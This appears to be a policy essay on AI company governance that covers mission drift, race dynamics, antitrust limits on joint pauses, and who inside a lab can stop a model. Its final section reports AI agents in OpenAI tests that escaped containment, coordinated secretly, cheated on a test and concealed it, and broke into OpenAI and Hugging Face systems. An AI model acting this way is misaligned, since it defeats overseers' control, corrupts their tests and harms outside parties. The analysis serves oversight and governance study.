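Critics usually say that boards and trusts meant to protect a mission will gradually give in to pressure for profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that a company can move away from its social purpose without anyone deciding to abandon it. Building frontier models takes more money than donors will give, so the company sells shares to investors and pays its staff partly in shares. After that, nearly everyone whose cooperation it needs gains when profits rise.

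A board or trust could resist any one demand, but investors supply money in stages and can ask for something at each stage. Partners can withhold computing power, and founders can threaten to leave. If the board or trust concedes a small point to avoid a damaging fight, the company will be larger, with bigger bills and more shareholders, by the time the next demand comes.

Staff who own shares matter most in this argument. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders", in Fried and Reiter's summary, because they will care more about profit than about the social mission. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies loses little if one of them delays a product, but an engineer may have most of her savings in her employer's stock. Unlike an outside investor, she can also stop work, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. The chapter concludes that drift may be "inevitable".

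OpenAI's history fits the pattern quite well. It began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it let investors into a subsidiary but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, with any profit above the cap going to the nonprofit. In 2025 it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. It took each step because it needed more capital. But the attorneys general prevented the largest proposed step, ending nonprofit control, so the drift was not inevitable while someone outside the company had the power to block it.

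Anthropic's finances show how hard it could be to turn down revenue. The company has made roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month, whether or not the company releases a new model. But the $117 billion raised in the listing makes a pause easier to afford, because it would cover payments at that rate for about twenty months.

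The argument probably underrates employees who joined for the mission. Anthropic's staff might refuse to help the founders overrule a trust that was plainly trying to prevent a disaster. In a less clear case, such as a delay over ambiguous test results, their shares could easily affect whom they believed. Drift is also hard to tell from an honest change of mind. A company that once thought a safeguard essential and now thinks it useless may have learned something, even if dropping the safeguard is profitable.

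### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but they reply to the drift argument that guardians may also do too much, in a way that defeats their own purpose. Investors then lose money and the mission also suffers, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble." Their main example is Ben & Jerry's.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for supporting progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To win the founders over, Unilever agreed to an unusual board of eleven directors. Unilever appointed two, and the other nine chose their own successors. Only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed.

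This independent board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The two sides often disagreed, but for about twenty years they settled their disputes in private. By the board's account, its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

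This peace ended with a dispute over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's there, and also sold it in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, including the West Bank. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in the Israeli settlements. Zinger could not easily comply, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on where they live.

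On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022, but would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had inserted the statement about staying against the board's wishes, and the board publicly accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement.

The backlash fell mainly on Unilever. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone had $111 million of its shares. Zinger and some of Unilever's shareholders sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territories. The directors' campaign to end those sales had led to Zinger, a licensee whose contract had been about to expire, owning the rights to continue them.

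The board sued Unilever the following month. A settlement in December 2022 provided for $5 million for human rights groups and purchases from Palestinian almond farmers, but it led to a second lawsuit in 2024 over which groups could receive the money and what Ben & Jerry's could publish about Gaza. Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, which listed its shares in December 2025. Later that month, Ben & Jerry's removed Mittal when it introduced term limits for directors, and most of the independent directors have since left.

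### How much three companies can show

Fried and Reiter infer that investors should be wary of guardians they cannot remove. They also interpret Anthropic's override clause as a sensible protection against a similar collapse. They do not claim such guardians always fail, and they say they don't know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society. Fried discloses that he has served as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

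Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had fully insulated guardians. Both went through a crisis, but two cases are weak evidence. If half of all such companies eventually had a crisis, two picked at random would both have one a quarter of the time. Ben & Jerry's also operated for two decades before its crisis, which is longer than most AGI forecasters would need a governance structure to last.

The boycott plainly hurt Unilever, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement. However, Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the press report they cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned, but the article they cite for this linked his departure to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the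 arrival of an activist investor.

The case may also be evidence of a different fault, the split of powers between Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever. The directors could make an announcement but did not control the chief executive, the company's website or its assets, so Unilever could undo their decision. With full control of the business, they could have ended the sales, though probably with even greater losses for investors. The split explains the damage to the mission better than the directors' job security does.

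Fried and Reiter's account of OpenAI is more open to dispute. They believe that the directors dismissed Altman at least partly because they thought OpenAI's safety mission required it, and that they achieved the opposite, since he returned and some of the most safety-minded researchers left. But WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal, found that product safety was not the reason for it. Some of the researchers might have left anyway. The directors put investors' money at risk for a few days but did not leave them poorer, since OpenAI was worth about $86 billion in the share sale planned at the time and about $500 billion two years later. Someone who thinks such guardians are too weak could cite the same events, because the directors had every legal right to act and still gave way within four days.

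The comparison also leaves out the size of the harm that guardians are supposed to prevent, since selling ice cream in the wrong place cannot kill millions of people. If guardians have even a modest chance of stopping a catastrophic release, the public might reasonably accept several expensive mistakes, although the investors who paid for them would not. Fried and Reiter reply that guardians at one or two companies will do little for society, because unguarded rivals will take the opportunities that guarded companies refuse.

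### Hershey, Novo Nordisk and DeepMind

Trusts or foundations have controlled several large companies for decades without a comparable collapse. Fried and Reiter argue that two of these companies, the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, avoid the problem because their controllers' missions mostly align with investors' interests.

The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes at Hershey and uses its income to pay for a boarding school for poor children. The trustees have good reason to want Hershey to be profitable, because the school then has more to spend. They can still disagree with other shareholders. In 2002 they decided to sell the company to diversify the school's investments, and the shares rose by about a quarter. Local people feared for their jobs, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, and the trustees gave up. The shares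 then lost most of their gain. Although the trust benefits from Hershey's profits, somebody outside the company still had to decide whose interests the trust should serve.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about three-quarters of the votes at Novo Nordisk and spends its dividends largely on research and humanitarian work. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, the foundation demanded a faster and more thorough change of directors than the board wanted. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over as chair of the company. The foundation's decision held, unlike that of OpenAI's directors in 2023. But the foundation wanted better commercial performance, so investors and staff had no obvious reason to oppose its aim.

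These two cases show that an insulated controller can be durable and decisive, but they provide little evidence about one that orders a company to give up profit to benefit strangers. OpenAI's Foundation resembles the controllers in these cases in one respect, in that it also relies on the company's shares to fund its charitable work. This may make it a more stable owner but less demanding in protecting the mission.

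Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 and promised an ethics board as part of the deal. For years afterwards, DeepMind's founders negotiated for a more independent legal structure, like that of a nonprofit, because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

Google had little reason to grant DeepMind legal independence. It owned the company outright, had covered years of heavy losses and would have given up control of research it considered central to its future. Ben & Jerry's founders got their flawed independent board because Unilever needed their support to complete the purchase. DeepMind's founders had already sold their company, and their main remaining leverage was the threat to leave. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

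## How competition rewards speed over caution

A board or trust can restrain only its own company. The argument's third premise is that competitors and investors reward speed. If so, even a well-governed company may take risks that its leaders dislike.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are racing to build AGI, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. All numbers in this example are invented. Each company can be cautious or fast, and a disaster destroys the prize for both.

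If both companies are cautious, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5%, so each expects 0.5 × 0.95 × 100, or 47.5. If one goes fast while the other stays cautious, the fast company wins 80% of the time but the risk rises to 15%, so it expects 0.8 × 0.85 × 100, or 68, and its rival expects 17. If both go fast, each again wins half the time, but the risk is 25% and each expects 37.5.

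| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is cautious** | 47.5 | 17 |
| **Company is fast** | 68 | 37.5 |

Going fast raises a company's expected payoff by 20.5 whatever its rival does, so both companies go fast. Each then expects 37.5 instead of the 47.5 it would expect if both were cautious, and everyone else faces five times the risk.

In the calculation so far, the companies lose only the prize in a disaster. If the person in charge also counts a disaster as a personal loss of *L*, going fast adds 0.1*L* to the expected loss, because it raises the risk by ten percentage points in either column. Caution becomes the better choice only when 0.1*L* is more than 20.5, so *L* must be above 205, or about twice the value of the prize.

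Someone who expects to die in the disaster could easily put the loss higher than that, but he might still race if he thinks speed adds little risk. If he believes that going fast against a cautious rival raises the risk only from 5% to 6%, his expected payoff from speed is 75.2, and he would race unless he put the loss above 2,770.

He might also think that his rival is more dangerous than he is. Suppose he believes a rival's AGI carries a 20% risk of disaster, while his own carries 5% if he is careful and 10% if he hurries. If he is careful, he wins half the time and the overall risk is 12.5%. If he hurries, he wins 80% of the time and the overall risk is 12%. Given those beliefs, even someone who cares only about preventing disaster should hurry. Frontier companies cannot all be the careful one, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that each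 may think it is and so keep going.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins the race, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

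A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second number, *µ*, sets how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is 2, the gap in ability between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

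In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to the team, so the higher chance of winning adds *εse*/*µ* to its expected payoff. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

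The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the risks of disaster are as follows.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by making an unlikely win riskier. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

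Knowing more about teams' capabilities also tends to increase risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Lower enmity between teams always reduces risk. For the five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 would lower the risk from 60% to 20%.

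The model shows that a race can be dangerous even if nobody in it is reckless, but its percentages are not forecasts. It has one race and one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months, share the market and can each cause an accident. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which leaves out safety work that also improves the product. The teams have no customers or regulators, and they never rate a disaster as worse than losing to their most hated rival, which is strange if the disaster could kill them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of the model's simplifications, such as that all teams feel equal enmity toward each other and that no gradual process leads to the final result.

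### Emissions tests in New York

Vehicle emissions testing in New York State provides evidence that real companies respond to competition in this way. The state requires cars to pass an emissions test, which private garages carry out at a price the state fixes. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. This saves the car's owner a repair bill but exposes other people to the pollution.

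Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 testing stations between 2007 and 2010. They compared stations by the number of others within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional nearby station was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher. On average only 7% of cars fail, so the researchers estimate that one more competitor leads stations to pass about one in every hundred cars that should fail. The increase was slightly larger, at 0.09 points, after they controlled for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

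Garages had a reason to be lenient, since failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the following year. Stations that test only an organisation's own vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. This suggests that the higher pass rates among competing garages did not arise just because garages cluster where cars are in better condition. The effect also appeared only in cars built before 2001, whose results were easier for mechanics to fake. Stations in their first year responded several times as strongly as established ones.

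The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences, but competition still made a modest difference.

Unlike garages, AI companies can compete on price, and their customers usually want a model that works properly. A garage owner who passes a dirty car risks little beyond his licence, while an AI company could ruin itself by wrongly approving a model. The study is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for any estimate of its strength in AI. But even a small effect could matter, because one wrongly approved model could do enormous damage.

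### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety framework a unilateral commitment to pause if the company could not meet its own safety standards for more capable models.

By June, Anthropic's position had become conditional. Felstead quotes an essay from the company's Anthropic Institute that says Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to the essay, a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world time to deliberate, and everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

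This reasoning matches the two-company example, in which a company that is cautious alone expects only 17. But the new offer also requires much less of Anthropic than the old promise, which could have made it lose its lead. Anthropic doesn't have to give up anything under the offer until rivals agree to stop and somebody works out how to check that they have.

The change is one of the clearer signs that competition weakens safety commitments, because a company gave up a burdensome promise and then defended its new position by pointing to rivals. Internal records from February would be stronger evidence than a public essay.

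On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned commitment. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included safety researchers and people who want faster development, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

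Anthropic's prospectus partly supports the accusation. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic responds to such criticism by arguing that staying out of the race would be worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive argued that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He said that Anthropic had tried to find a middle way by showing that a careful company could also succeed commercially.

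### The statements of September 2026

Amodei published that essay on September 12. He argued mainly that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because agents at OpenAI had recently broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

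He had dismissed earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But he thought that spending an extra year or two studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. The first, which Anthropic committed to, is to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third is an agreement with authoritarian governments. The first is the only step a company can take alone, and it does not require the company to slow down.

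Other leaders responded quickly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed and made the same commitment on evaluators, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but left the details open. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman also told staff OpenAI was considering slowing down.

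Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the leaders' statements as sincere. They argue that each company moves faster than it thinks wise because it can slow its own work but not its competitors'. If they are right, the statements are unusually direct evidence for part of the argument's conclusion, that companies take risks their own leaders would reject.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but he points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* goes further, suggesting that heavier regulation would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors.

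A company leader who sincerely fears a disaster and one who wants to protect a lead would both propose a general slowdown, so readers can't infer the motive from the proposal alone. Acting against the company's own interests would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators carries some risk for the company, since outsiders may find embarrassing things. Holding back a profitable model while rivals released theirs would be much stronger evidence.

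### Computing commitments

AI companies also put pressure on themselves by reserving computing power years ahead. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments differ depending on what they include. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz puts total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by *The Information*, a technology news site, of up to $517 billion in agreements over the eleven months to August 2026.

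Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion a year at that rate. Without growth, revenue would not cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September, let alone salaries. The $800 billion equals nearly twelve years of revenue at that rate.

Commitments on this scale make slowing down expensive, but they don't show that rivals forced Anthropic to race. The company signed the contracts itself and could foresee their effect. It would defend them by arguing that a developer without enough computing power falls behind and loses influence over how others behave.

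Anthropic would also still have income if it paused training better models, because it could keep selling its existing ones. It could use the spare capacity for safety research. How long customers stayed would depend on how quickly its rivals improved.

### How much room a company has to slow down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leading team can take some precautions and still win. When all the teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, but a team that leads by 1 or more can take every precaution without losing.

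The faster the field is moving, the further a company falls behind when it pauses. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. If two companies are level and one stops for *m* months, the other's models will handle tasks 2^(*m*/4) times as long. That is 9% longer after two weeks, about 1.7 times as long after three months and eight times as long after a year. On this rough calculation, a company can test for a few more weeks without falling far behind, but a year's pause could leave it unable to compete.

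Recent experience suggests that leading AI companies have some room to be careful. Gibson reported in September that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards and make sure it met a cybersecurity threshold. By late October, Mowshowitz was naming Astra's quality as one reason for Anthropic's weaker third quarter, so OpenAI had stayed at the frontier despite the delay. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% that quarter, even though its models had slipped against competitors' in practical quality. Mowshowitz thought this growth was poor by Anthropic's standards, but it would be high for most companies.

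Customers may reward some kinds of caution. Amodei wants companies to compete on safety, and businesses have reason to avoid a model that leaks their data or wrecks their systems. Buyers notice more than capability. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention and users' dislike of several models among Anthropic's difficulties that quarter.

Customers are much less likely to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers. A bank choosing an AI model will care whether the model invents figures, but it has little commercial reason to ask whether the model could help a terrorist make a pathogen. The New York drivers were happy to have a less honest test because the pollution fell mostly on other people. Customer demand is therefore a better safeguard against unreliable products than against harm to other people.

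This suggests that companies sometimes use their rivals as an excuse. Competition from Airbus pushed Boeing to choose the quicker way of updating the 737, but Boeing's directors were still free to ask whether the change was safe. Similarly, an AI company cannot blame competitors for its own failure to tell its board about a bad test result, because telling the board would take only an afternoon. The excuse is more believable for long pauses, where the company also has to consider China. Rosenbacke and colleagues report Amodei's view that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down.

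Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic said it would expect these figures to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development. It was in effect admitting that it would run its research differently if its rivals slowed down too.

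### Proposals for shared limits

A shared limit could remove the advantage of speed. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026). If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. Under the proposal, each company would adopt the same series of limits and promise not to cross the next one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

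Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on AI's capabilities relative to people as a way to keep humans in control. The limits would move over time, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because a limit that rises whenever safeguards are adequate is only as strict as whoever judges the safeguards. If each company judges its own, the proposal adds little to the safety frameworks companies already have.

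Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's results on pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. But he argued that pretraining loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. It is measured after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't capture what the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

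Other measures might close that gap, but enforcement is harder. In the two-company example, a company that breaks a joint promise of caution gains 20.5. If its rival has a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed 41 to make cheating unprofitable. Neither Pachocki's limits nor Kaplan's reply had created such a penalty by early December.

Sharing data on capabilities may also make companies less cautious. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that learns a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. But companies need this data to check that others are obeying a limit on capability, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. It would help if companies also disclosed their precautions, so that each could see whether the others were keeping to the agreement.

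### Antitrust limits on an agreement to slow down

American competition law may forbid a joint pause by AI companies, the kind of agreement most likely to work. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and Felstead argues that a joint pause looks very much like one.

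He applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement. It is high if they sign a contract to stop together, and in between if each company contracts separately with the same auditor. Binding promises, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

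Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would have to warn of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

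The two-company example shows why judges are right to be wary. An agreement to be cautious raises each company's expected winnings from 37.5 to 47.5, and companies fix prices for the same reason, to make more money. Unlike price fixing, this agreement also cuts everyone else's risk from 25% to 5%, but a judge could not easily verify that. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the federal agencies that collaboration between AI companies can help competition, but that the central question was whether a particular collaboration would hurt consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A pause would deliberately do both, at least for a while.

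The government could reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026. An article in Lawfare proposed that the two agencies promise, in formal guidance, to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, and that lawmakers create legal protection for responsible coordination. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, but he considers it the least likely to happen soon. He opposes any general antitrust exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

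Antitrust law helps explain why the companies have no binding agreement to slow down, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". But the law does not prevent a company from testing a model for another month, or setting a limit on its own models and keeping to it.

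## Who inside a company can stop a dangerous model

Antitrust law allows an AI company to hold back its own model, but someone inside the company must have the power to order it. Stop authority is the recognised power of an identifiable person or body to halt the training, internal use or release of an AI system. Most people who work on safety can only advise or warn, and managers can proceed anyway. A right to delay is stronger, but it is temporary. If a safety team can hold a model for only two weeks, an executive who wants to proceed can wait until the hold ends.

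Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can shut a system down, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do it. Technical control is of little use if the person who has it learns about the problem a month late.

### Five decisions about one model

A company trains a model, connects it to tools such as a web browser, lets its own staff use it, releases it to customers, and may later have to withdraw it. A model can do damage before its release, for instance if someone steals it or it breaks out of a test. A veto over release would come too late to prevent that damage.

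At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards but cannot stop a model itself. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's "Leadership" can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The group's leadership rotates on one-year terms, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI said this brings in fresh perspectives, but it may also discourage a chair from opposing executives who will influence the chair's next job.

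OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026 allows continued development and internal use of a model when the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not name the person who decides this.

OpenAI's Astra model went through this process in the summer of 2026. After a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At that level, the company requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model. It had released the model by September 3, and its *Safety overview* described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

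Test results quickly led to a public warning and extra safeguards, so the process had some effect. But the company's published conclusion cannot show whether anyone argued for stopping the release and was overruled.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves decisions to an "appropriate governance function". If a model could help someone make a weapon or attack computers, this function must accept the remaining risk before release, but need not do so before further training or use by staff. If a model is very good at AI research or at evading oversight, the function must also approve high-risk internal deployment. Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section thin.

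The table compares what the two companies have published.

| Decision | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue training | No approver named; a Critical model needs safeguards | No approver named; deployment safeguards not required |
| Connect to tools | No separate approval in its frameworks | No separate approval in its framework |
| Internal deployment | No approver named; remaining risk must be acceptable | "Appropriate governance function", but only for high-risk uses of certain models |
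| Release | Executives; the board's committee can halt it | Launch Review forum |
| Withdrawal | Response teams contain incidents; no final decision-maker named | The governance function reviews major new evidence; no final decision-maker named |

At Anthropic, the executives make all five decisions, subject to the board, because the trust has no authority over daily management. Until February 2026, the company's policy was more specific and gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause that month, but according to the update page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gives the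 trustees better information but does not let them stop a model.

Connecting a model to tools should probably require separate approval, because it lets a system that writes text also take actions. Companies may also leave some approvals to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that it is unclear which important decisions companies reserve for people, and that formal human approval may not mean a human made the decision. For example, a manager who approves 200 requests from an AI agent in an afternoon has probably thought about few of them.

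A company may also have less reason to stop a model once a rival has released a similar one. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if another developer had already done so. Google DeepMind similarly considers what other public models can do, because its own release may then add little danger. This is reasonable for each company individually, but it means that the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone else.

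### A name on every decision

In *Who Can Say No?*, their October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask AI companies to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the company can stop a system, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
- Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it?

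To explain adequately who can stop a dangerous model, a company would need to name a person, give a date, give a number that someone else can measure, and describe a stopping procedure that somebody has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything should say so.

They also propose that the company write a decision record before acting. It would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse course. Someone would add the outcome later. The record would cover releases and also early choices, such as which incidents to treat as minor. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that named the decision-maker but not the challengers, so that junior staff could object safely.

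Settling in advance whom to blame for a disaster could change the decision to release a model. Suppose a manager suffers a personal loss of *b* if she approves a model that causes a disaster, and *c* if she delays a model that was safe. If the probability of disaster is *p*, delay is better for her when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* being above *c*/(*b* + *c*). With invented values of 50 for *b* and 1 for *c*, she delays any model with more than about a 2% risk of disaster.

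Now suppose ten people approve the model together and share the blame equally, but anyone who objects bears the full consequences of a needless delay. Each person's *b* falls to 5, so nobody objects until the risk is above 17%.

Publicly naming one manager brings the threshold back down to 2%, but only if she can object without risking her job. If the chief executive punishes needless delays, so that *c* rises to 10, the named manager also waits until the risk is above 17%.

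Blame can also make people too cautious. If an accident would do only five times as much harm as a needless delay, the right threshold for stopping a release is a 17% chance of the accident, and a manager who stops at 2% will hold back many useful models. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging managers by whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, whatever the outcome. This is a good rule, but angry victims and politicians may not follow it after a disaster.

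A named decision-maker would probably improve incentives if she had real authority to stop a model and could not easily lose her job for using it. Otherwise the company would mostly be choosing a scapegoat. The effect is weakest for the worst outcomes, because blame does not deter someone who thinks nobody would survive to assign it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that theory does not prove their measures would work, and disclose that three of them develop tools for this kind of decision review.

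### The incident in OpenAI's tests

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training and cybersecurity tests got past the restrictions meant to contain them. They communicated with each other when they were supposed to be separate, cheated on a test and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise a brief on the case that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published on September 21.

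OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and deleted their messages. This did not change the agents' behaviour, and they created a new channel within days of the tests restarting.

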